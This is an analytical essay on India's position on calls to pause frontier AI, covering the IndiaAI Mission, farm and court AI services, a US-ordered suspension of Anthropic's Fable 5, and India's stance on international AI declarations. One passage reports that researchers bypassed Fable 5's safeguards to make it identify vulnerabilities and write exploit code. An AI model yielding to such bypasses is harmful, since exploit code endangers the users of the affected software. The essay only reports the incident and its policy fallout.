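The cabinet's March 2024 announcement supports the sources. In it, the cabinet set out the aims of "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India" and promised investment in indigenous foundation models. A model could meet both aims while being years behind the best models.

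Ten months later the minister sounded more ambitious. DeepSeek had just startled the industry by nearly matching the American leaders at a fraction of the reported cost. On 30 January 2025 Vaishnaw said that at least six developers could create foundation models within eight to ten months at the outside, and perhaps within four to six, according to Aryan (2025), in *India's foundation artificial intelligence model in 8-10 months*. These models would be able to compete globally, because efficient algorithms would cut the cost and time of building them. Vaishnaw set India's nearly 15,000 high-end processors beside the 2,000 that DeepSeek had used and the 25,000 behind GPT-4. In March the Press Information Bureau was still describing India's computing capacity as nearly nine times DeepSeek's. (DeepSeek's 2,000 processors all worked on one model, so the comparison flatters India.)

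"Compete globally" probably did not amount to a promise to reach the frontier. It can mean matching the best model in the world or only selling a cheap one abroad. The criteria for choosing developers suggest the second meaning, or an even more domestic aim. They covered the team, its approach, its ethics, its finances and the model's usefulness for problems specific to India. None of the criteria Aryan lists required a model to match a foreign rival.

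The timetable slipped anyway. The ten-month limit expired at the end of November 2025, and Sarvam-105B came out more than three months later. By early November 2026, six developers in the scheme had released something, if Gnani's speech model counts.

In September 2025 Vaishnaw said the mission would now prefer small models for particular sectors, such as farming and law, although large general ones would still be needed, Aryan reported in *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs*. But the ministry awarded BharatGen 988.6 crore rupees, about two-thirds of a 1,500-crore allocation, to build models of up to one trillion parameters as well as smaller ones, according to The Tribune. At 140 rupees an hour, the whole grant would buy about 10²⁶ operations on H100 chips, which is California's threshold. BharatGen could not spend everything on one run, because it also has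 to pay for people, data and failed experiments. Still, a year before the briefing, the ministry had agreed to fund a plan for a model almost ten times the size of anything India has released.

The Ministry of Finance's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India* describes the frontier as highly concentrated and says that training advanced models requires increasing amounts of capital, computing power, data and energy. Takshashila Institution found 11 mentions of AI in the 2026 budget speech, all of them about uses in areas such as agriculture and education. Both documents suggest that the government is not planning to compete with OpenAI.

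Up to the spring of 2026, the record mostly shows a government that wanted India to have its own models. The words "indigenous" and "sovereign" recur, and developers had to be based in India but did not have to be leaders in the field. S. Krishnan did say in June that India "won't be second to anybody", but he was speaking at the launch of Varya, a 14-billion-parameter video model that its makers promoted mainly for its low price.

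Events over the summer are harder to fit into this account. At the end of July Sarvam AI announced a model of more than a trillion parameters, due within six months, that would be competitive in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research. Kanchwala, in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*, describes it as a direct competitor to the frontier systems of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The ambition is the company's, not the ministry's, but Sarvam AI trained its existing models on the mission's processors. The government was also set to take a stake of 1 to 2 per cent in return for subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. Gupta's report that the ministry was hurrying indigenous frontier models along is also from July.

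Eight days after the briefing, the Hindi daily Jagran reported that K.B.S. Sidhu, a retired senior civil servant, wanted Punjab to get its share of a 20,000 crore rupee central government fund, which the paper calls the National Frontier AI and Compute Fund. His request is weak evidence that anyone has approved the money, let alone spent it. But if the fund goes ahead under that name and at that size, it will be nearly twice as large as the whole IndiaAI Mission, and "not necessarily" will no longer describe India's intentions well.

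Building a trillion-parameter model would not by itself put India at the frontier. The Chinese company Moonshot released one, Kimi K2, in July 2025. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. That took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the European threshold. To reach California's threshold with the same amount of text, Sarvam AI would have to train a model that uses more than a trillion parameters for each token, over a hundred times as many as Sarvam-105B uses.

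## What putting applications first means in practice

The ministry's sources said that India wanted applications and models that work for its people. Under this applications-first policy, the government prioritizes uses of AI and models for local needs over frontier models when it allocates money, processors and data. The policy doesn't forbid anyone from training a very large model, and the government can also fund one, as it has with BharatGen.

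It is easy to confuse the policy with three other things:

- A preference for small models is a decision about size. Small models are cheap and can run on a phone, which suits many applications, but a laboratory can also build a small model that nobody uses.
- Owning domestic models is a matter of control. A country can own a model and do little with it, and an Indian service can be very useful while running on a model from California.
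- Buying foreign AI gets the technology into people's hands without any building. A government that gave every clerk a subscription to ChatGPT would have adopted AI, but it would not have developed an application.

Indian officials tend to recommend small models and domestic models together with applications, and to warn against mere buying.

### Who set the policy out, and why

In 2024, Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys, argued at a Meta event in Bengaluru that India should become the "use-case capital of the world" instead of trying to build "one more LLM" (large language model) (Business Today, *Why Nandan Nilekani is facing social media heat after US Anthropic curbs*, 2026). Vaishnaw later used almost the same phrase when he talked of making India the capital of AI applications.

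The fullest official statement is in the AI chapter of the Economic Survey 2025–26, the finance ministry's annual report on the economy. The finance ministry argues mainly from cost. Export restrictions keep the best processors scarce, so trying to catch up with the frontier would involve "prohibitive fiscal costs". Data centres also compete with households and factories for electricity and water, and the chapter estimates that an AI data centre uses up to two million litres of water a day. India has many people who know AI, and potentially very rich data on health, farming and finance. The finance ministry thinks small models for particular sectors would make better use of both. It adds that India, as a latecomer, can avoid the power-hungry designs and heavy debts of the countries that moved first.

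The ministry's economists supported this with a simulation of ten years of data-centre growth. In the baseline case, demand grows by 24 per cent a year, operators borrow at 9 per cent, and new power takes three years to reach the grid. Operators wait at first for finance and later for GPUs, and the queue for GPUs keeps growing. With easier credit, they wait less for finance but still cannot get enough GPUs. The chapter gives this as a further reason to prefer small models on local hardware. But the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The economists chose India's share of world GPU demand themselves (4 per cent in the baseline, 6 per cent with easier credit) and made access partly random. An Indian official has complained of the opposite problem, too few customers for the GPUs already in the country.

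The chapter concedes that Indian attempts at frontier work will yield know-how that other developers can use. It also warns against simply relying on other countries' models, because "passive consumption is the riskiest position of all."

The finance ministry recommends a new AI Economic Council to "calibrate the pace of AI adoption", because firms might replace workers faster than the economy can find them other jobs. The council could sort uses of AI into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer". This does not contradict the sources in the September briefing, who rejected a pause in research, but it is in tension with the briefing because it would be a kind of slowdown in applications, which India is supposed to put first.

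In February 2026 the government showcased both AI applications and AI models. While it held the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the agriculture minister launched Bharat-VISTAAR, an AI adviser for farmers, in Jaipur. In *Bharat VISTAAR Agriculture AI Tool Launched In India*, Free Press Journal took the timing as a sign of the government's push to bring AI into farming at the grassroots. Three AI models made the headlines at the summit, according to Madgula's *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* (2026).

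By August the IndiaAI Mission had produced 62 prototypes and 20 deployed solutions, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. Twenty deployments is modest after more than two years, although other departments run their own services outside the mission.

### Services for farmers, patients and speakers of Indian languages

Bharat-VISTAAR is one of those. Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, proposed it in the 2026 budget speech to raise farm productivity and reduce farmers' risk, and set aside 150 crore rupees for its first year, Firstpost reports. Farmers can dial 155261 on any phone and talk to an assistant called Bharati. The service can explain ten central government schemes, including crop insurance and farm credit, and it started in Hindi and English, according to Tech Observer's *Centre Launches AI-Powered Bharat-VISTAAR Platform for Farmers*.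 Its advice on crops, weather, prices and pests draws on government databases and the work of the national agricultural research council, according to Vikaspedia, a government information site.

It is not clear whose language model Bharati uses or how many people call. *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), by the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, gives the number in its title as the service's impact. India had about 146 million farm holdings at the 2015–16 agricultural census, so 140 million looks like an estimate of everyone the service is meant for, and it doesn't measure whether Bharati's answers are right.

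Krishi Saathi, a chatbot from the non-profit Wadhwani AI, is better documented. Farmers phone a government call centre, where human advisers used to search several sources while the caller waited. Now an adviser can ask Krishi Saathi, which turns forecasts from the Indian Meteorological Department into short summaries in 11 Indian languages. Wadhwani AI says that call centres in 11 states and 3 union territories use it and that it has resolved more than 279,000 queries.

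Krishi Saathi runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in 2024. The application serves local needs, but its model is foreign and far behind the frontier of 2026. The forecasts come from Indian meteorologists, so the model only has to find and rephrase them, and the adviser has a chance to catch a mistake before the farmer hears it. Still, it is Wadhwani AI itself that describes the queries as "resolved", and a count of queries doesn't show how often the summaries were wrong.

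The published results for FarmerChat, an assistant that farmers consult directly by voice or text, are no more reliable. Its developers use ratings from agricultural experts to improve its answers. AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's library of data and models, lists FarmerChat as having more than 400,000 users in India and a target of a million by April 2026. The operator, Digital Green Trust, reports more than 1.6 million answered queries and more than 900,000 farmers "helped daily". If 900,000 farmers each asked one question a day, the service would pass 1.6 million queries within two days, so the 900,000 is more likely a running total.

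The operator also reports that FarmerChat's net promoter score rose from 21 to 72. This score is the percentage of users who would strongly recommend a service minus the percentage who are lukewarm or hostile. It measures satisfaction, not the quality of the advice, and farmers can be very satisfied with bad advice until they see the harvest. A proper evaluation would have agronomists mark a sample of answers without knowing their source. It would then compare the yields or incomes of farmers who had the service with those of similar farmers who did not.

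Some of the health applications in the Economic Survey have even less to do with frontier models. In southern India, clinics use AI with thermal cameras to look for early signs of breast cancer without expensive equipment, and health workers in the east carry low-cost devices that screen for oral cancer. These tools only have to recognise suspicious patterns in one kind of image, so they don't need wider abilities such as writing code or passing law exams. But the Ministry of Finance gives no figures for the cancers they find or miss. In education, the ministry says a pilot in 18 classrooms in Pimpri-Chinchwad made pupils more engaged and teachers more focused, but it mentions no comparison with classrooms outside the pilot.

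The government can rely more on domestic work for AI tools in Indian languages. The ministry's Bhashini programme provides speech and translation tools for other digital services, so someone who can't read a form might be able to complete it by talking. It uses models from Indian research groups, including AI4Bharat at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. A foreign government could not cut off a model that Indian researchers trained and that runs on Indian computers.

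### A court helpline on a foreign model

In February 2026, the Indian organisation Adalat AI launched a WhatsApp helpline that litigants can ask for the date of their next hearing. The helpline gives updates on cases, translates and summarises documents, and answers questions in Indian languages using Anthropic's Claude, BestMediaInfo reports. Anthropic was also working with India's EkStep Foundation to bring Claude to farmers.

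An application like this usually reaches the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Adalat AI's software receives the litigant's question, adds instructions and perhaps the case record, and sends everything to computers that Anthropic controls. The model generates an answer there, and the software passes it back to the litigant. Adalat AI can own its software, its data and its relationship with the courts, but it does not have a copy of Claude.

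American export controls can apply to this chain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may have to block foreigners from using restricted models through API calls, including calls from internal tools and autonomous agents. Users may not know which model they are using.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. The order included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

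The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The court helpline began four months before Fable 5 came out, so it probably kept working. If the order had covered every Claude model, the helpline would have had to find another model or stop that evening.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) objects that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. If so, the order did little to keep a dangerous ability from foreigners. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique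 in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often.

The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Switching to another American company would not have removed the risk. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

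India was Anthropic's second-largest market, so it had a lot at stake. Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest IT company, had arranged to give Claude to 50,000 employees and to build products on it for banks, hospitals and public bodies. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 14 June some people were proposing a domestic AI fund of 500 billion rupees a year, nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget. Others wanted India to turn to open-source and Chinese models.

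Critics on social media revisited Nilekani's 2024 advice. They had a point, because a country that doesn't build frontier models can still depend on them. The better its applications become, the more people lose when the underlying model becomes unavailable. But "one more LLM" would not have replaced Fable 5 unless it was about as capable, and no Indian model is. A weaker domestic model could have kept simpler services running, such as translation or case updates.

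### The assurance from Washington

S. Krishnan of the ministry raised the matter in Washington on the sidelines of the Pax Silica summit, an American-led effort to build AI supply chains without China. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said on 25 June, while the controls were still in force. He added that the Americans had explained how they would ensure access would not be a problem for "trusted partners", according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

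Krishnan went further with the South China Morning Post, saying US officials had mentioned that access to technology, once provided, "will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). This is the Indian side's account of the conversation, and his "I think" suggests the commitment may not have been firm.

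Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary for economic affairs, was more guarded in public. In ANI's *US-India AI Talks* (2026), he spoke of "a gradual measured approach to how we release Anthropic's models". Krishnan had also told Seth that the Americans were considering an internal review of models before their release. Such a review could make sudden withdrawals rarer, since officials would raise their objections earlier. Indian developers might also get new models months later than American developers, and a promise not to cut off access "once it is provided" would not prevent that delay. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the letter of 30 June, in which the Commerce Department kept its power to restore the controls.

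### Indian models for critical work

Besides relying on the assurance, the government asked NITI Aayog in mid-June to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. It also planned more data centres in India so that processing would stay in the country. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports both steps, citing the Economic Times. Government sources told ANI on 30 June that they were backing Indian models to achieve "strategic autonomy". Months before the cut, the Economic Survey had already warned that relying on foreign companies for AI could limit India's diplomatic choices. It also said that complete self-sufficiency was neither feasible nor efficient, so India should protect its critical functions and keep trading for the rest.

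By November the answer was more specific. On 3 November the ministry presented Soket's EKA-1 and two small models from ZenteiQ as suitable for specialised work and for secure sites without an internet connection, according to Webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026). Six days later Business Standard reported that the government was likely to push for Indian models in critical state-run sectors such as defence and aerospace. An official said this could include asking critical departments, in Delhi and the states, to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely. The government had already asked some sectors, including defence, to review how they might use the mission's models. The report relied on unnamed officials and described the push for Indian models as likely, not as ordered.

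The columnist Srinivasan (2026), in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, defended a similar aim the same day. He argued that India must be a country that nobody can switch off, but that it does not have to build the best model. That standard seems sensible for defence networks cut off from the internet, which can't send requests to Claude anyway and so lose little by preferring Indian models.

The preference for Indian models could do much more harm in cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If attackers get hold of something similar, a power company defending itself with a much weaker Indian model may be worse off than one that uses a foreign model and risks suddenly losing access to it. The company would probably do best to use the strongest model available and keep an Indian one as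 a backup.

Domestic models also depend on American technology, since developers train them largely on Nvidia chips. But a ban on chip sales would take effect slowly because the processors already in Indian data centres would keep running, whereas Fable 5 stopped within hours.

The Economic Survey favours open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone download them and run them on their own computers, because they are cheap to adapt and reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. Sarvam AI has announced a service for running other developers' open-weight models, some of them Chinese. Critics asked whether a publicly supported company should do this. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, think the question is legitimate but blame government policy more than the company, because officials have picked a few champions without building an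 industry around them.

The restriction the official described in November concerns frontier models developed by non-Indian companies. Read literally, it would rule out even a Chinese open-weight frontier model running on a computer in Delhi, which nobody in Beijing or Washington could switch off. Officials may therefore worry about what a foreign model might do inside a critical system, as well as about losing access to it.

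## The argument that India has no reason to pause

Many Indian services depend on what foreign laboratories do. The ministry's sources nevertheless argued that calls to slow those laboratories left India with nothing to pause. They made the argument in a few spoken sentences. Written out in full, it runs:

1. The calls ask for a pause or slowdown in work on frontier models.
2. India does not do that work and does not intend to.
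3. A call to pause some kind of work gives a country a reason to pause only if the country does that work.
4. So the calls give India no reason to pause.

The sources did not state step 3, probably because it seems obvious that nobody can stop doing what they have never started. Step 2 is a little stronger than what they said, since in PTI's report they qualified their denial of the intention with "not necessarily".

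The steps do lead to the conclusion, but the conclusion is narrower than what the sources told PTI. Business Standard quotes them as saying there was "no reason we should pause any of our research", but there could be reasons other than calls from abroad. For example, if a clinic found that its AI screening tool was missing tumours, it ought to suspend the tool regardless of those calls. To support the broader claim, the sources would also have to show that nothing within India counts in favour of a pause, which they did not try to do.

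If India does no frontier work, as the argument holds, the government could agree to a worldwide halt to frontier training without interrupting any current Indian project. Any reluctance to agree would have to come from plans for the future, or from how a halt abroad would affect India.

### The benefits a pause would delay

The sources' remark about models that work for India's people implies a second argument, that a pause would delay useful services, such as those for farming and translation. Sweta Kumari made this argument openly a week later in Business Standard, writing that for India a slowdown could delay capabilities that are only beginning to emerge. She cited the technology executive Sandip Patel, who thinks India's more relevant goal is AI that is affordable, useful and secure.

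This argument weighs costs against benefits. A pause is worth having if

(reduction in the chance of a disaster) × (harm the disaster would do) > (benefits lost by waiting).

For a chatbot that rephrases weather forecasts, the left side is practically zero, so even modest benefits outweigh it. This is true whether or not anyone has asked India to stop. The left side grows as India's models become more capable, so the argument weakens gradually rather than ending when an Indian model reaches the frontier.

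On its own, though, the argument would also excuse American laboratories from pausing, since they can point to lost benefits too, and theirs may be larger. India's case differs in the claim that its work adds hardly any risk, and that claim depends on how far India is from the frontier. So the second argument needs much of the same evidence as the first.

The argument is also a reply to a request that nobody had made. A halt to frontier training would leave every Indian application running, including the farm service that uses an OpenAI model from 2024. India would lose indirectly, because its developers would wait longer for better foreign models to build on. That loss could be considerable, since The Week's *India needs more than a summit* (2026) describes India as having the world's largest ChatGPT user base. But the loss would come from a pause by others, which gives India a reason to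 have a view on whether they should stop.

### Risks where the agents run

The calls may be about frontier laboratories, but the dangers extend beyond them. An agent built in California can damage a server in Pune, and in October the government warned about AI agents on Indian systems. The Paris Call for AI safety and security, a declaration by governments and companies dated 9 November, states that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). If the risk comes with the product, a country with many users has as much to fear as one with many developers.

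A defender of the ministry can reply that the argument starts from what the callers wanted, not from where harm falls. Even the bluntest of them, a group of more than 60 civil society organisations and experts, asked for a global moratorium on "frontier AI", according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Stopping an Indian company from training a language model also wouldn't protect the server in Pune. Its owner would be better off with limits on what agents can reach, tests before they are deployed, and a duty to report what goes wrong. The sources said much the same when they answered the question about agents by talking about reporting.

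That reply works for research but not for deployment, and PTI's opening sentence, that India sees no reason to slow its AI "efforts", covers both. A bank that can't predict what an AI agent will do with customers' accounts has good reason to wait before deploying it. The finance ministry's economists had already proposed a category of AI uses to "defer", although their concern was jobs. If the analysts who spoke to CNA are right that adoption is India's more immediate concern, the question of how fast to adopt AI needs a separate answer.

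Frontier work abroad has since apparently delayed India's AI rules, even if Indian research could continue. On 6 December, when its consultation paper on AI regulation was a month late, the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models to explain the delay, Hindustan Times reports.

### An exemption that may run out

"We are not at the frontier end of it" describes India's position now, and many influential Indians want that to change. Sarvam AI has promised a trillion-parameter model. Its co-founder Pratyush Kumar told a business conference that India could rent other people's models for now, "but you have to build it", according to AskFuzz's summary of a Times of India report. In a speech in early December, S. Krishnan of the ministry said that India should develop its own products in robotics and "physical AI" (AI that controls machines), not merely support innovations from elsewhere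 (IANS, *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge*, 2026). His ambition goes well beyond applying other people's inventions, although robots are not frontier models in the usual sense.

*India's AI opportunity lies beyond the race for bigger models* (Prabhu and Mathur, 2026) is harder to classify. Suresh Prabhu, a former cabinet minister, and Shobhit Mathur want India to "absolutely participate in this race", but they see little value in becoming the second-best version of what someone else has built. They suggest that India find out how a human brain learns so much from so few examples on about 20 watts, when OpenAI reportedly needed more than 100,000 GPUs to develop GPT-6 Astra.

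Building a model that learns like a child could put India at the front of the AI race if it succeeded, though it sounds like a way to stay out of it. Such a model might also be very capable while staying well below the legal thresholds for training computation.

In the sources' defence, a reason can be good now and lapse later, and India can reconsider if the facts change. Kapoor and Saad, writing for the Institute for Competitiveness, an Indian think tank, give some grounds for thinking that the facts won't change soon. They argue that foreign companies established themselves in India during the years it held back, which makes it harder for domestic models to grow.

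"Frontier" is a relative term, but the danger a model poses mostly doesn't depend on how it compares with other models. If the best Indian laboratory stayed two years behind the leaders, in September 2028 it would have a model as capable as the ones that alarmed researchers in September 2026, and the ministry could still truthfully say that India was not at the frontier.

It is unclear how much that would matter. By 2028 developers may or may not know how to make such a model safe, and defenders may or may not have used newer models to fix the weaknesses an older one could exploit. Either way, nobody could tell from India's rank in the race whether its model was dangerous. The ministry's argument would be stronger if it named a level of capability at which it would pause and reconsider, but the sources did not name one.

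### Whether exceptions weaken an agreement

A country can have a reason to join a pause on work it doesn't do if staying out would make others less likely to stop. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for rich countries but not for developing ones, including India. Before diplomats had finished the text, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty of that kind, and the United States never ratified the protocol. India had a fair case for its exemption, since its emissions per person were far lower than America's, but American opponents still used the exemption to argue against the treaty.

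An Indian exemption probably wouldn't do the same to an AI agreement yet. When the Trump administration explained why it opposed a halt, it talked about China. India isn't training the models in question, so its promise to stop would hardly have changed the administration's mind. The objection would be much stronger if Indian laboratories caught up, or if foreign ones could escape a pause by moving to India.

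The best reply is that a limit on capability, like the one OpenAI's leaders proposed in November, needs no exceptions. It would bind India as much as the United States, but India would have nothing to stop. Indian developers could keep building farm advisers and speech models without weakening the limit, and nobody in Washington could accuse India of free riding. But a government can give this reply only if it accepts the limit. The sources said only that "the issue is coming up with frontier models", not that the limit applies to India too and that India is below it.

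So step 3 survives if "pause" means stopping work. It fails if the question is whether India has a reason to promise anything.

### A frontier laboratory in Hyderabad

Sixteen days before the briefing, newspapers reported that HyperVault, a subsidiary of Tata Consultancy Services, would build a data-centre campus of up to one gigawatt on more than 250 acres in Hyderabad. This project is a better test of the argument than any Indian model. According to The Pioneer's *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026), the campus is meant for "frontier AI companies, hyperscalers and global enterprises" (hyperscalers are very large cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Google). HyperVault and its partners expect to invest up to 70,000 crore rupees, or $7.4 billion (Stan, 2026, *TCS commits $7.4B to a one-gigawatt AI campus in Hyderabad*). That is nearly seven times the five-year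 budget of the IndiaAI Mission.

A gigawatt is an enormous amount of computing. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server and the cooling is included, so a full campus could run about 700,000 of them. At 40 per cent efficiency they would perform

700,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations a second.

| Training run | Operations | Time on the full campus |
|---|---|---|
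| Sarvam-105B | 7.4 × 10²³ | 44 minutes |
| California's threshold for a frontier model | 10²⁶ | 4 days |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 weeks |

These times assume that one customer rents the whole campus and links all the chips together, which is unlikely. But newer chips do more work for the same power, so the actual times may be shorter. Even a tenth of the campus could pass California's threshold in about six weeks.

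The Pioneer's report names no tenant, but suppose a foreign laboratory rents the campus during a pause and trains a model above the agreed limit. The researchers, the money and the finished model would all be foreign, so this wouldn't be what the sources call "our research". Taken strictly, their argument implies that India has no reason to stop the work because India isn't doing it.

That can't be right, because Indian officials could inspect the building and order the operator to cut the power, and no other government could do either without India's help. Step 3 is wrong because a pause depends on who can stop the work, not on who does it. A better version would be that a call to pause gives a country a reason to act if it controls the place where the work is done or the company doing it. Under that version, India would have a reason to act from the day training began in Hyderabad, even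 if every Indian developer were still a hundred times below the frontier.

The ministry could answer that this is for the United States to deal with. An American pause could apply to American companies abroad, and the United States also has some control over chip exports. Those powers might be enough to hold an American laboratory to an American pause. They would not help if the laboratory came from a country outside the agreement, or if other governments agreed to a pause that the United States had declined to join.

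Whether a pause would apply also depends on what the tenant does with the chips. If it only runs a released model for paying customers, there may be nothing to stop, because even the strictest calls for a pause would leave existing models in use. If it runs thousands of copies of an unreleased model to design the next one, that is the "automated AI development" the laboratories' employees worried about in July, even if nobody in the building is training a model at the time. An inspector would find it hard to tell these two uses apart. Reinforcement learning also looks a lot like serving customers from outside, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks. India would need access to the laboratory's records as well as to the building.

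The case may soon become real. In Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, a report of 27 October, Ankit Tiwari and Reva Goujon attribute India's data-centre boom to a 20-year tax holiday and to cheap land and power from the states. They argue that the boom makes India central to the American strategy for exporting AI. At the February summit in New Delhi, a panel moderator said Microsoft had pledged $20 billion to India and Google $15 billion, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Chat Intel Tata Electronics CDAC & Asia Group* (2026). If Indian demand doesn't use all the new data centres' capacity, foreign customers are the natural alternative.

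Telangana's chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, told reporters that having this computing power in his state "gives us an advantage", and he is probably right. But India would find it hard to claim the advantage of hosting frontier companies while treating the models they train there as none of its concern.

### What India has signed, and what it hasn't

Even if India has no reason to pause, it could still support a pause by others. The sources took no position on a halt elsewhere.

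The government's conduct abroad gives a partial answer. In the autumn of 2026 it faced four international texts or appeals:

| Date | Text or appeal | What governments were to do | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, explore a new international institution | Not among the first signatories |
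| 9 November | Paris Call | Help build common evaluation of frontier models and rapid alerts about incidents | Did not sign |
| 15 November | San Francisco Declaration | Secure supply chains and protect sensitive technology | Signed |
| 23 November | UN Secretary-General's appeal | Agree a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | Backed UN cooperation in general terms |

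The September call came out on the same day as the briefing in New Delhi. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the office of the President of the Republic of Finland, carries the names of leaders from 20 countries and of the president of the European Commission. The 20 include Kenya, Moldova, Kazakhstan and Iceland, and none of these four is close to training a frontier model. Their leaders evidently thought they should still take a position on frontier AI.

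The call asked companies to accept testing before deployment and UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It did not ask for a pause. One of its requests, shared reporting of serious safety incidents, is close to what the ministry's sources said India was already working on at home. The applications-first argument therefore doesn't explain why India's name was missing.

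Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* lists India among the notable countries that did not sign the call, along with France, Japan, South Korea, Britain, the United States and China. It also warns that not signing is different from opposing the principle. That caution is sensible, especially since other leaders could still join.

By November, three of those absentees, France, Japan and Britain, had signed the Paris Call, but India had not. Nine governments signed, as did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers among them promised ways to shut their models down "including during training and internal use", a commitment that a country hosting a large data centre might want from the companies using it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is weak,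 which suggests that signing would have committed India to little.

Coolness towards France is an unlikely explanation. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, co-chaired the 2025 Paris AI summit with Emmanuel Macron. In June 2026 Macron said their countries shared an ambition for reliable, open and safe AI, according to the Paris Guardian's *Shared ambition of reliable, open, safe AI* (2026).

Six days after Paris, India did sign a declaration with the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists ten signatories and describes working groups on supply chains, innovation and the protection of critical technologies from misuse. Friendship with the United States doesn't by itself explain why India kept away from texts that Washington wouldn't sign, because other countries signed both kinds. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had joined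 the September call, Japan and Britain had joined the Paris one, and all five also signed in San Francisco.

At the United Nations on 26 September, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each country's freedom to create its own models in line with its national priorities, according to Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). In the same debate, Germany's foreign minister urged countries to agree on common safety requirements for the most capable models. The two positions are compatible as long as India's models stay below the capability level at which the requirements begin, but they may conflict if India intends to go above it.

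António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made his appeal in Barbados on 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted both the one-year deadline and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that the work should include common baselines for frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

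India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, said in the same Council debate that India supports international cooperation on governing technology, including through the UN, "with due regard to national priorities and developmental needs". In IANS's account, *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies* (2026), he neither accepted nor rejected the deadline and did not mention a pause. He was more pointed in criticising export controls and licensing that widen the technology gap, and a tendency to treat developing countries as "mere consumers without any agency or stake" in how others develop and regulate AI.

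This may be the real reason India has kept its distance from agreements on frontier AI, though no official has said so in these speeches. A halt at today's level would keep the current leaders ahead. India has refused for more than half a century to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that it permanently divides countries into those allowed nuclear weapons and those that are not. India could easily suspect that a pause would do the same with AI. This objection would apply to a pause that kept countries in their current positions, but much less to one that let any country proceed once it could show that its model was safe.

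India has also preferred to steer the international discussion toward other topics. In *From Safety to Impact*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Bhatt (2026) traces the AI summits from Bletchley Park in 2023, where governments discussed existential risks from frontier systems, to New Delhi in 2026, where the main themes were adoption and development. More than 90 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which Harish presented to the Council as an answer to the digital divide.

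Some Indian commentators want the government to take up safety too. Three days before the briefing, Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged it to legislate now and set an example for other emerging economies. Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) reports that experts who spoke to PTI in early October wanted India to have its own safety framework rather than a copy of the American one, and that they had deepfakes and cyberattacks in mind. Neither proposal requires India to pause anything, and both assume that a country behind the frontier can still have a policy on it.

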